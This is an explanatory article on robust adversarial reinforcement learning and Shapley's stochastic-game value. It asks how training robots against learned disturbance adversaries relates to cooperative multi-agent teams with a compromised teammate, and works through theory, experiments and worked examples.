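# Robust adversarial reinforcement learning and what carries over to cooperative teams with an adversarial member

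## Background: agents, games and cooperative teams

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning makes a controller, such as the software that moves a robot's legs, more robust by training it together with a second learned controller that pushes the robot towards failure. The first controller is the protagonist, and the second is the disturbance adversary. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) proposed the method in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* for robots that learn in a simulator and then have to work in the physical world, where friction and mass never quite match the simulator's values.

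A problem that looks similar arises in cooperative teams of learning agents. One member, called an adversarial teammate, may work against the others because its hardware has failed or an attacker controls it. The members that still pursue the team's goal are called honest agents. The two problems overlap a good deal mathematically, which raises the question of how much of what researchers know about protagonists and disturbance adversaries also holds for honest agents and adversarial teammates.

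One scene illustrates both settings. A legged robot walks across a yard in gusting wind. Beside it, two wheeled robots carry a heavy beam, one at each end, and an attacker may control one of them.

### One agent

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. At each time step the agent observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The state then changes to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. For the walking robot, the state is the angle and speed of every joint, the action is a set of motor torques, and the reward might be the distance covered in that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action,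 not on how the robot got there.

The discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets how much later rewards count. A reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 69 steps away counts about half as much as one now. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$, here 100 steps, is called the effective horizon.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from a given starting state if it follows the policy throughout:

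$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

A related function, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ afterwards. In a finite Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is optimal from every state, so a lone agent never needs to randomise, but an agent facing an opponent may need to.

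Most of the experiments on adversarial training use policy-gradient methods. The policy is a neural network with adjustable parameters $\psi$, and training moves the parameters in whatever direction raises the expected reward $J(\psi)$. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the theorem that makes this practical:

$$\nabla J(\psi) = \sum_s \mu(s) \sum_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\, \nabla \pi(a \mid s).$$

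Here $\mu(s)$ measures how often the current policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. No term requires the derivative of the physics, so the agent can estimate the whole expression from experience. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, runs the policy for an episode and computes, for each step, the discounted reward $G$ that followed it. It then applies the update

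$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha \gamma^t\, G\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Actions that preceded high rewards become more probable. The estimates are noisy, so practitioners usually subtract a baseline from $G$, or replace $G$ with the output of a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the value.

All of this raises expected reward under the transition probabilities the agent encounters in training. If the walking robot trains only in still air, the objective does not reward a gait for staying stable in a gust.

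### Two agents

A Markov game extends the model to several agents whose actions jointly determine the next state and the rewards. Chen and colleagues trace the framework to Shapley (1953) and Littman (1994). With two agents, the transition probability becomes $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$, and each agent $i$ has its own reward $r_i(s,a_1,a_2)$. In the robot example, the wind can be the second agent, so that $a_1$ is the motor torques and $a_2$ is the force of the gust.

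*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025) calls a game cooperative if all agents have the same reward function, zero-sum if it has two players and $r_1 = -r_2$, and general-sum if the rewards have no such restriction. Robust adversarial training is zero-sum because the protagonist receives $r$ and the disturbance adversary receives $-r$.

$V(\mu,\nu)$ is the protagonist's expected reward when it follows policy $\mu$ and the adversary follows $\nu$. If one policy stays fixed, the other agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, because the fixed opponent is just another source of randomness in the transitions. An optimal policy in that process is a best response to the fixed policy, and any single-agent learning algorithm can search for one. A method can therefore train the protagonist and the adversary in turns with off-the-shelf software.

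A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which every agent plays a best response to all the others, so that none gains by deviating alone. Learning algorithms usually reach one only approximately. One measure of the distance from equilibrium, which *Simultaneous AlphaZero* calls NashConv, is the sum of what each agent could gain by deviating alone. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

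Robustness needs two further quantities, which differ in who commits first:

$$\text{maximin} = \max_{\mu} \min_{\nu} V(\mu,\nu), \qquad \text{minimax} = \min_{\nu} \max_{\mu} V(\mu,\nu).$$

The maximin value is what the protagonist gets when it commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the most damaging reply. This is the natural definition of a guarantee, because a robot's designer has to fix the controller before knowing what conditions, such as weather, it will face. The minimax value is what the protagonist gets when the adversary commits first and the protagonist replies. Replying is never worse than committing first, so the maximin value is at most the minimax value. The difference between them is the duality gap.

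Randomisation can close the duality gap, as a one-step example shows. The robot braces left or right, the adversary sends a gust from the left or the right, and the robot earns 1 if it braced on the correct side and 0 otherwise. With deterministic choices, the robot earns 0 if it commits first, because the adversary sends the gust from the other side, and 1 if the adversary commits first, because the robot can match it. The duality gap is therefore 1, the largest possible in this game. If both sides can randomise, a robot that braces by coin flip earns 1/2 on average whatever the adversary does, and an adversary that flips a coin holds every robot to an average of 1/2. Both values are then 1/2, so the gap is 0. The two values are provably equal in all finite two-player zero-sum games with randomised policies, and Pinto and colleagues start from the same equality in formulating their method.

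### A team with one reward

The two robots carrying the beam share one reward, such as the distance the beam travels without tipping, so their interests don't conflict, at least while both are honest. The task is difficult because each robot measures only its own wheel speeds and the force on its own gripper, and has to infer the rest.

The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It keeps the states, the joint transition $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ and a single reward $R(s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ that all agents receive. It adds a set of possible observations for each agent and the probabilities with which they occur. A single observation rarely settles what the state is, so each agent keeps a history $h_i$ of what it has seen and done. Its local policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ depends on that history alone. The joint policy is the product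 of the local ones:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid h_1,\dots,h_n) = \prod_{i} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

Because the joint policy has a product form, any randomising the robots do is independent. They cannot both act on the same coin flip unless someone gives them a common signal. This restriction does not lower the team's best achievable return in a fully cooperative task, where an optimal deterministic joint policy always exists, but it may lower it a great deal against an adversary that exploits predictable behaviour.

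Partial observation also makes planning far harder. Amato illustrates this by counting the deterministic policies that an exhaustive search would have to examine for two robots, each with two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, each robot can face seven different histories and so has $2^7 = 128$ policies, which makes 16,384 pairs. Over five steps, each robot can face 31 histories, and there are about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ pairs. Finding an optimal plan takes polynomial time for a finite Markov decision process but is NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP, which in practice means doubly exponential time in the worst case.

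If every robot could see the full state, most of this trouble would disappear. We could treat the team as a single agent whose action is the whole list $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, solve that problem, and give each robot its part of the answer. But the number of joint actions would still grow exponentially with the size of the team, so five robots with ten actions each would have 100,000 joint actions. Most current methods compromise by training the agents together in a simulator, where the learning algorithm may use the true state and everyone's observations, and then having each agent act on its local history alone.

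A shared reward does not make every Nash equilibrium a good one, either. Suppose the beam has low handles and high handles. If both robots use the high ones they earn 2, if both use the low ones they earn 1, and if they differ they drop the beam and earn 0. Both using the low handles is a Nash equilibrium, since a robot that switches alone goes from 1 to 0. It therefore matters which equilibrium training finds in a team, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, where all equilibria give the protagonist the same reward.

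### Where the gust and the teammate meet

The next state is drawn from $P(s' \mid s, a_{\text{robot}}, a_{\text{wind}})$ for the walking robot in the wind, and from $P(s' \mid s, a_{\text{left}}, a_{\text{right}})$ for the robot at the left end of the beam. In both cases it depends on the robot's own action and on a second action that the robot does not control, and the reward has the same structure. If an attacker takes over the right-hand robot, the beam transmits a force to the left-hand robot, much as a gust pushes on the walking robot.

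Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) formalize a cooperative team that may include adversarial members in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*. "Byzantine" is a term from distributed computing for a component that may behave in any way, including the worst possible one. At the start of an episode, each team member receives a hidden type, 0 for honest and 1 for adversarial. Each member's honest policy proposes an action, but if the member's type is 1, an adversarial policy replaces that action before it reaches the environment. The transition and the shared reward depend on the actions the agents carry out. If the honest policies stay fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and Li and colleagues use this to prove that a worst-case adversary exists against any fixed team.

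*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) uses the same idea to prove an exact equivalence. The attacker controls a fixed subset of the team, sees the planned joint action and may overwrite that subset's part of it. The team's maximin value then equals the value of a robust Markov decision process, a model in which the transition probabilities can be anything within a given set and the planner maximises the worst-case value. A compromised teammate can therefore be a disturbance in the strict sense, but the proof requires that a central controller plans for the whole team and that the attacker has no overall budget linking its choices at different steps.

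A deterministic team policy is good enough when the attacker sees the plan before acting, but randomisation can be essential when the attacker must act without seeing it. In the bracing example, flipping a coin to decide which way to brace doesn't help if the attacker chooses the gust after seeing which way the robot has braced.

The analogy between the wind and a teammate has a weak point that isn't visible in the equations. With the wind at zero, the walker is back in its original task, so Pinto and colleagues treat ordinary reinforcement learning as training against an adversary of zero strength. Setting a teammate's actions to zero doesn't restore the original task. If the right-hand robot does nothing, the beam stays on the ground, because the task was built around its help. The left-hand robot should also rely on an honest partner's push, so a policy that braces against every push may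 give up much of its nominal performance, meaning its reward when no adversary is present.

### The assumptions to test

A theorem about protagonists and disturbance adversaries carries over to teams if its assumptions still hold there. If they don't, the result either needs a new proof or is false for teams. An empirical lesson has no list of assumptions to check, so it carries over if experiments on teams reproduce it.

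Four assumptions do most of the work in the single-agent case:

- One defender. A single protagonist chooses all the defending actions from one policy. The honest members of a team choose separately, from different observations, and the maximum in the maximin value then ranges only over products of local policies.
- A known opponent. The disturbance adversary is always there and always hostile, and the protagonist never has to wonder which forces come from it. A team member may not know which of its partners is adversarial, or whether any of them is.
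- A bounded disturbance. Pinto and colleagues let the adversary push only at chosen points on the robot's body and limit the force, and they warn that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing its task. An attacker that takes over a teammate gets everything that the teammate's motors can do.
- A representative training adversary. The hope behind the method is that a policy which withstands the learned adversary will also withstand the disturbances that come later, such as a heavier torso or a slippery floor. There is already reason for caution in teams. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 82,000 experiments and found that policies robust to noise in every agent's actions may still fail when a single agent's observations are noisy.

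These assumptions can fail separately. Kalogiannis, Anagnostides and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games*, drop only the first. In their setting, several agents with identical rewards and no explicit communication face one adversary, whose identity everyone knows and whose reward is the negative of the team's total reward. Li, Guo and colleagues also drop the second assumption, since their honest agents must learn from experience which partner has become adversarial.

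## Training against a learned disturbance

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL for short, builds on an old idea in control engineering: an error in the model of a machine has the same effect as a force acting on the machine. Suppose a robot's leg pushes a body of mass $m$ upwards with force $F$. According to the model, the body's upward acceleration $a$ satisfies $ma = F - mg$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the real body is heavier by $\Delta$, then $(m+\Delta)a = F - (m+\Delta)g$, which rearranges to

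$$ma = F - mg - \Delta(g+a).$$

The heavier body moves exactly as the lighter one would if someone pushed down on it with a force of $\Delta(g+a)$. A controller that withstands every such push can therefore carry the extra mass, even if its designer never knew about it.

### H-infinity control and the first learned disturber

H-infinity control, which engineers developed from around 1980, turns this idea into a guarantee. Let $w$ be the disturbance and $z$ the error that the designer wants to keep small, such as the tilt of a pendulum. The designer looks for a controller under which a system that starts in its target state satisfies

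$$\int_0^\infty z^{\top} z \, dt \;\le\; \gamma^2 \int_0^\infty w^{\top} w \, dt$$

for every possible disturbance. (By convention $\gamma$ is also the symbol for the discount factor, but here it is a gain.) It limits how strongly the system amplifies disturbances into errors, so a smaller $\gamma$ means a more robust controller.

A modelling error creates a feedback loop, because the force it produces depends on how the machine moves, as $\Delta(g+a)$ does. If the gain from disturbance to error is at most $\gamma$, the small-gain theorem guarantees that the system remains stable under any stable modelling error whose gain from error back to disturbance is below $1/\gamma$, because each trip round the loop then shrinks the disturbance. With $\gamma = 2$, for instance, the controller tolerates any stable modelling error that turns one unit of error into less than half a unit of disturbance.

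Finding such a controller amounts to solving a zero-sum game with the value

$$V^* = \min_u \max_w \int_0^\infty \left( z^{\top} z - \gamma^2 w^{\top} w \right) dt,$$

where $u$ is the control. The opponent gains from the error but pays for the size of its disturbance, so it has a reason not to push without limit.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Morimoto and Doya, 2005, with an earlier conference version) brought this game to reinforcement learning. The learner has an actor that chooses the control $u$, a disturber that chooses the disturbance $w$, and a critic that predicts the value. At each moment the reward is $r(x,u) + \gamma^2 w^{\top} w$, where $x$ is the state. The actor maximises the accumulated reward and the disturber minimises it. Both add random noise to their outputs to explore. When the outcome is better than the critic predicted, the actor shifts its output towards the noise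 it just added, and the disturber shifts away from its own.

The method was tested on a simulated pendulum. Near the upright position, the equations are almost linear and H-infinity theory gives the exact solution, which the learned controller closely matched. A controller was then trained to swing the pendulum up from below, with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. When these were raised to 3 kg and 0.3, the robust controller still succeeded and an ordinary reinforcement-learning controller did not. At the original settings, however, the robust controller needed more swings than the ordinary one. One pendulum with one altered setting is a small test, but later work adopted its design of training on one set of physical constants and testing on another.

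### The game and the algorithm

Pinto and colleagues applied the approach to simulated robots with many joints, using neural networks for both players. They argue that a designer can't list every way a simulator might differ from reality, and that sampling all possible disturbances is infeasible because there may be more of them than actions. A learned adversary concentrates on the disturbances that do damage. They also replace the penalty $\gamma^2 w^{\top} w$ with a fixed limit on the adversary's force.

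The game is the zero-sum one from the previous section, with the protagonist's expected reward summed over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$V(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_{1,t}, a_{2,t})\right].$$

The adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Both players observe the state and act simultaneously, so neither sees the other's current action. The aim is to train a protagonist that achieves the maximin value.

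For a finite game, dynamic programming can find this policy, but it has to solve a small matrix game at every state, at a cost that Pinto and colleagues put as exponential in the number of actions. A robot with continuous joint torques has infinitely many. They therefore let the two networks learn in turns:

1. Give both policies random initial parameters.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run a batch of episodes with both players acting, keep the states, the protagonist's actions and the protagonist's rewards, and pass these to a standard policy optimiser, which updates $\mu$. Repeat this $N_\mu$ times, with fresh episodes each time.
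3. Freeze the protagonist. Run new episodes, keep the states, the adversary's actions and the negated rewards, and update $\nu$ with the same optimiser. Repeat this $N_\nu$ times.
4. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

The optimiser can be any single-agent algorithm, because a frozen opponent is effectively part of the environment. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same alternation with a later algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, to train flight controllers for small uncrewed aircraft.

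The designer also has to decide what the adversary may do. Pinto and colleagues prefer to give it different powers from the protagonist's, which the designer can aim at the robot's weak points. For example, it may push on a foot or change the friction of the floor, neither of which the protagonist can do. The more obvious choice is to let the adversary act through the protagonist's own motors, which they compare to a driving student and an instructor fighting over a car with dual controls. The designer is free to choose the adversary's powers because the adversary is a training device, unlike an attacker inside a team.

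### The worst-percentile argument

Why should training against such an adversary make a policy robust to anything else? Pinto and colleagues answer with a measure from finance and robust control. Let $\rho$ be the reward that a policy can expect under one particular version of the physics. Ordinary training fixes the physics and maximises $\rho$. Averaging $\rho$ over many versions is an improvement, but a policy with a good average may still fail completely in some of them. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, averages over the bad cases only:

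$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho \mid \rho \le Q_\alpha(\rho)\right],$$

where $Q_\alpha(\rho)$ is the reward that a fraction $\alpha$ of cases fall below. With 100 equally likely versions of the physics and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the average reward over the worst ten.

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) had already trained policies directly on this measure in *EPOpt*. Their algorithm draws a set of simulators with different masses, friction coefficients and joint properties, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy on only the worst fraction of the episodes. On a one-legged hopping robot, policies trained with a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over when the mass changed even slightly, while a policy trained on the worst tenth of episodes, with masses drawn from around 6, stayed up across the whole range they tested.

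RARL has no list of physical parameters to vary. Pinto and colleagues argue that it doesn't need one, because an adversary that minimises the reward "ends up sampling trajectories from worst-percentile" without anyone computing a percentile. The adversary's maximum force then takes the place of $\alpha$, with a larger force corresponding to a smaller $\alpha$.

This motivates the method but is not a theorem about it. A percentile requires a probability distribution, and RARL has none over versions of the physics. The adversary chooses forces without any specified probabilities, so a limit of, say, five newtons doesn't correspond to a particular $\alpha$.

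A theorem linking CVaR to an adversary does exist, and it shows what RARL would need. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, consider an adversary that can multiply the transition probabilities at each step by factors $\delta_t$, subject to a budget for the whole trajectory:

$$\delta_1(x_1 \mid x_0)\,\delta_2(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots\delta_T(x_T \mid x_{T-1}) \le \eta.$$

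They prove that the worst expected cost such an adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the undisturbed cost at level $\alpha = 1/\eta$. (They work with costs, so the bad tail is the high one.)

For example, suppose a robot takes two steps on a wet floor and slips on each with probability 1/10, independently. Two slips happen in 1% of runs and exactly one in 18%. The worst tenth of runs, ranked by number of slips, therefore consists of the 1% with two slips and another 9% with one, and its average number of slips is $(0.01 \times 2 + 0.09 \times 1)/0.1 = 1.1$. An adversary with a budget of $\eta = 10$ can make the first slip certain, which uses up the budget. The second slip still happens with probability 1/10, so the expected number of slips is again 1.1. If the budget were renewed at each step, the adversary could make both slips certain.

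RARL's adversary is the renewable kind, since it may push with full force at every step. Chow and colleagues describe models in which the worst can happen at each step as very conservative compared with theirs. The adversary in their model also only reweights events that could have happened anyway, whereas RARL's applies forces that produce motions the undisturbed simulator would never generate. Pinto and colleagues write their simulator with deterministic physics, so there are no transition probabilities to reweight, but a push on the foot can still knock the robot over.

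In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Seita and colleagues (2019) point out that both of RARL's players optimise an expected reward, so the probability of a catastrophe matters only through its effect on that expectation. This is also evidence against the CVaR reading. They instead train a risk-averse protagonist against a risk-seeking adversary, measuring risk by the disagreement among several value estimates. The protagonist crashed substantially less often than agents trained without an adversary.

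### The experiments

Pinto and colleagues ran RARL on standard control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Their preprint covers five tasks, and the conference version adds a four-legged robot called Ant. They used Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) as the optimiser, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The baseline was TRPO without an adversary. All the policies were networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and training lasted 100 iterations for the pendulum and 500 for the other tasks.

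The outcome of such training depends a good deal on chance. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, only a small fraction of runs produce a stable walk. Pinto and colleagues therefore trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. The table lists where the adversary could push and the reward each method's best policy earned without any disturbance, plus or minus one standard deviation.

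| Task | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum (a pole on a cart) | Centre of the pole | 1000 ± 0.0 | 1000 ± 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah (a flat two-legged runner) | Torso and both feet | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (three links in a viscous fluid) | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one leg) | Foot | 3614 ± 2.16 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | Both feet | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |
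| Ant (four legs) | All four feet | 5299 ± 91 | 5482 ± 28 |

The forces are two-dimensional at each point, except in Swimmer, where the adversary's action is three-dimensional. Pinto and colleagues don't report how large the forces could be.

Pinto and colleagues write in their abstract that RARL policies "outperform the baseline even in the absence of the adversary". Their table supports this on three of the six tasks. RARL's best policy is about 7% better on HalfCheetah, 8% better on Walker2d and 3% better on Ant. On the pendulum, both methods reach the maximum score. On Hopper and Swimmer, RARL's best policy is about 1% worse, a difference larger than the standard deviations reported beside it.

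The learning curves support the claim better. They show the mean reward over all 50 policies for HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d, and RARL ends with the higher mean on all four. On Hopper, its reward also varies much less between runs. RARL's higher mean and slightly lower best score suggest that it had fewer failed runs, and the paper's plots of reward by percentile show the same improvement in reliability for HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper.

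RARL can beat the baseline in this comparison because TRPO isn't a perfect optimiser. The baseline trains on exactly the quantity that the test measures, so with perfect optimisation it could never lose to a policy trained to resist pushes. In practice, TRPO's weaker runs get stuck in poor gaits, and the pushes may help by shaking a policy out of them. Pinto and colleagues compare the adversary to hard-example mining, the practice of training a classifier mostly on the cases it gets wrong. Under either explanation, the result concerns how well training works and doesn't show that robustness comes without a loss in performance. There is less reason to expect the same improvement in a team whose members rely on one another's help.

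A protagonist might have learned to handle only the adversary it trained with. To check this, Pinto and colleagues froze each trained protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. RARL policies did better than the baseline across the percentiles, which Pinto and colleagues attribute to the protagonist having trained on similar adversaries. Because the new adversary was the same kind of learner, the test rules out overfitting to one particular set of network weights but provides little evidence about other types of disturbance.

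*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to RARL and several successors, all trained with a newer optimiser, soft actor-critic. Plain RARL scored higher than two of the later methods on all four tasks, for example 258 against 233 and 229 on a running task for a two-legged walker. Wu and colleagues' own method scored higher still, at 300. They used five random seeds per method, and the standard deviations are often as large as the differences. They also didn't train an adversary against the policies from ordinary training, so the results don't measure how much adversarial training itself helps.

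The tests that matter most for RARL's original purpose involve no adversary. Pinto and colleagues trained each policy with the standard mass and friction, then tested it with different values. HalfCheetah's torso, for instance, had a mass of 6.36 during training and between about 3 and 8 in the tests. As the mass moved away from its training value, RARL policies kept more of their reward than the baseline on InvertedPendulum, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. When the friction changed, the baseline's reward fell sharply and RARL's fell less. Pinto and colleagues also varied mass and friction together for HalfCheetah and Hopper, and RARL earned much more reward than the baseline for most combinations. They left out Swimmer because its policies hardly react to either change.

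These results are stronger than they may look next to those of Rajeswaran and colleagues, because RARL's policies had encountered only forces in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their policies on varying masses before testing them on varying masses.

The only baseline, however, is TRPO trained without any disturbance. Pinto and colleagues recommend a learned adversary over a random one, but they don't report results for a protagonist trained against random pushes of the same size. Some of the gain in robustness may come from being pushed at all rather than from the adversary's learning, and the experiments can't separate the two effects. Pinto and colleagues also don't give values for $N_\mu$ and $N_\nu$, the number of updates per phase, so it is unclear whether both methods learned from the same amount of simulated experience.

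The adversaries learned sensible strategies. When the cart stood still and the pole was leaning, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, because the cart could have slowed down. Hopper's adversary pushed horizontally while the robot was in the air and lifted the foot while it was on the ground, reducing its grip.

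### Two steps without a proof

Pinto and colleagues describe the algorithm as repeating its two phases "until convergence", but they don't prove that the phases converge. The theorem they cite, that the maximin and minimax values are equal, implies that an equilibrium exists, but not that two learners taking turns will reach it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) notes that the equilibrium can be prohibitively hard to find for neural-network policies, and later analysis found that the alternation can be unstable even in simple linear systems. Each round also ends with the adversary's updates, so the algorithm returns a protagonist that has never trained against the final adversary. This would make no difference at an equilibrium, but away from one, the protagonist may perform well against earlier adversaries and still be vulnerable to the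 latest.

The other unproved step is from withstanding an adversary's forces to withstanding changes in physics. For H-infinity controllers, the small-gain theorem justifies this step, given a bound on the gain of the modelling error. RARL computes no such gain, and its adversary can push only at a few points. In Hopper, for example, a heavier torso acts like an extra force on the torso, as in the equation at the start of this section, but the adversary can push only on the foot. A policy that withstands those pushes is therefore not guaranteed to carry a heavier torso, though the mass tests show that it often can, in a simulator and for moderate changes. The adversary's forces can mimic a change in friction more closely. The grip of a foot is at most the friction coefficient times the force pressing it to the ground, so an adversary that takes a tenth of the weight off the foot reduces the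 available grip as much as a 10% lower coefficient would.

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) states that work in this tradition assumes someone has chosen the set of disturbances so well that a policy robust to the whole set will also perform best in deployment. Others have tried to make the training disturbances more representative. In *Extending Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Considering Adaptation and Diversity*, for example, Shioya, Iwasawa and Matsuo train several adversaries against one protagonist and, in a separate extension, penalise an adversary for straying too far from the test conditions.

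When the threat is a compromised teammate, the designer doesn't need to use forces as a stand-in for differences in physics. The threat is itself a policy that chooses actions, so the designer can train the team against a policy that controls the same motors. Training may still not converge, and several honest agents now have to learn at once, each from its own observations.

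## The value of a two-player zero-sum Markov game

Robust adversarial training looks for the protagonist's maximin policy without a proof that it will find one. However, Shapley (1953) proved in *Stochastic Games* (the older name for Markov games) that a Markov game between two opposed players has a value, which is a single number that the protagonist can guarantee and the adversary can stop it from exceeding. The proof also gives a way to compute the value.

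### Shapley's theorem

The theorem covers games with finitely many states and actions. Both players observe the current state and act simultaneously, as in robust adversarial training. Shapley doesn't discount rewards, but play stops after each step with some positive probability, whatever the players do. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) points out that a discount factor has the same effect, because $\gamma$ can stand for the probability that the game continues. If play stops with probability 0.1 at every step, a reward $t$ steps away arrives with probability $0.9^t$.

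Under these conditions, the game has a value from every starting state, and each player has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. The proof below is close to the one in Kalogiannis's lecture notes, *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (2021).

Suppose we already knew the value $v(s')$ of the game from every possible next state. The present step would then be a matrix game, with a row for each action of the protagonist, a column for each action of the adversary, and the entry

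$$r(s,a_1,a_2) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_1,a_2)\, v(s').$$

Every finite matrix game has a value if both players may randomise, since its maximin and minimax values are then equal. Let $\mathrm{val}$ denote that number. Shapley's operator $T$ takes a guess $v$ and returns a new one:

$$(Tv)(s) = \mathrm{val}_{a_1,a_2}\left[ r(s,a_1,a_2) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_1,a_2)\, v(s') \right].$$

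Value iteration applies $T$ repeatedly. It converges because $T$ is a contraction, meaning it moves any two guesses closer together.

If every entry of a matrix changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the value of the matrix also changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The protagonist can keep its old optimal mixture of rows, and its expected payoff against any column falls by at most $\varepsilon$. The adversary can keep its old optimal mixture of columns, so the payoff rises by at most $\varepsilon$.

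Now compare the matrices that $T$ builds from two guesses $v$ and $w$. The rewards and transition probabilities are the same in both, so each pair of entries differs by $\gamma$ times an average of the differences $v(s') - w(s')$. An average can't exceed the largest difference, so

$$\max_s |(Tv)(s) - (Tw)(s)| \le \gamma \max_s |v(s) - w(s)|.$$

If $T$ left two different guesses unchanged, the distance between them would be at most $\gamma$ times itself, which is impossible. $T$ therefore has exactly one fixed point, $v^*$. Value iteration converges to it from any starting guess, and after $k$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error.

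We still have to show that the players can secure $v^*$. Suppose the protagonist uses, in every state, the optimal mixture for the matrix built from $v^*$. Whatever the adversary does, the expected reward of the current step plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state is at least $v^*(s)$. Over $t$ steps, the expected discounted reward plus $\gamma^t$ times the expected value of the state reached is therefore at least $v^*(s_0)$. The second term vanishes as $t$ grows, so the protagonist gets at least $v^*(s_0)$. The same reasoning for the adversary shows that the protagonist can't guarantee more.

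This guarantee holds even if the adversary knows the protagonist's policy, remembers the whole history and changes its behaviour halfway through. It requires only that the adversary acts without seeing the outcome of the protagonist's current randomisation.

The contraction argument needs discounting, but Mertens and Neyman proved in *Stochastic games have a value* that finite games without discounting also have a value. A player in an undiscounted game may lack an optimal policy because, as Littman notes, in many such games it is best to postpone a risky action forever.

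### A coin game with one defender

Consider the bracing example from the first section, repeated indefinitely. At each step, the adversary chooses heads or tails, and the protagonist, which can't see the choice, earns 1 if it chooses the same side and 0 otherwise. There is one state, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the game is worth $v$ from the next step onwards, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 + 0.9v & 0.9v \\ 0.9v & 1 + 0.9v \end{pmatrix}.$$

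Both players do best by flipping a fair coin, so the value of the matrix is $0.5 + 0.9v$. Solving $v = 0.5 + 0.9v$ gives the fixed point $v^* = 5$.

Value iteration from $v = 0$ produces 0.5, then $0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.95$, then 1.355. The error starts at 5 and falls to 4.5, 4.05 and 3.645, shrinking by a factor of exactly 0.9 each round. It takes 59 rounds to get within 0.01 of the true value, 5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value would be 50 and the same precision would take 848 rounds.

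As in the one-step version, a protagonist that never randomises can guarantee nothing, however complicated its pattern of heads and tails.

### Minimax-Q

Value iteration requires the transition probabilities. Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, learns from experience instead. It keeps a table $Q(s,a_1,a_2)$ of the reward to expect if the players take these two actions now and play optimally afterwards. After each step, it observes the reward, the next state and both actions, and applies the update

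$$Q(s,a_1,a_2) \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,Q(s,a_1,a_2) + \beta\left[ r + \gamma V(s') \right],$$

$$V(s') = \max_{\mu} \min_{a_2} \sum_{a_1} \mu(a_1)\, Q(s',a_1,a_2).$$

Here $\beta$ is a learning rate that decreases over time, and $\mu$ is a mixture of the protagonist's actions. A linear program finds $V(s')$, the largest value that some mixture can guarantee against every opposing action. Ordinary Q-learning, the single-agent method that Littman adapted, uses a maximum instead of the maximin, and its Q-values do not depend on an opponent's action.

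In 1994, Littman had no proof that minimax-Q converges. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recounts that he and Csaba Szepesvári later worked out convergence conditions that minimax-Q satisfies. He also learned that Shapley's value iteration for games (1953) came before Markov decision processes (1957), which are the special case of Markov games where the adversary has only one action in each state.

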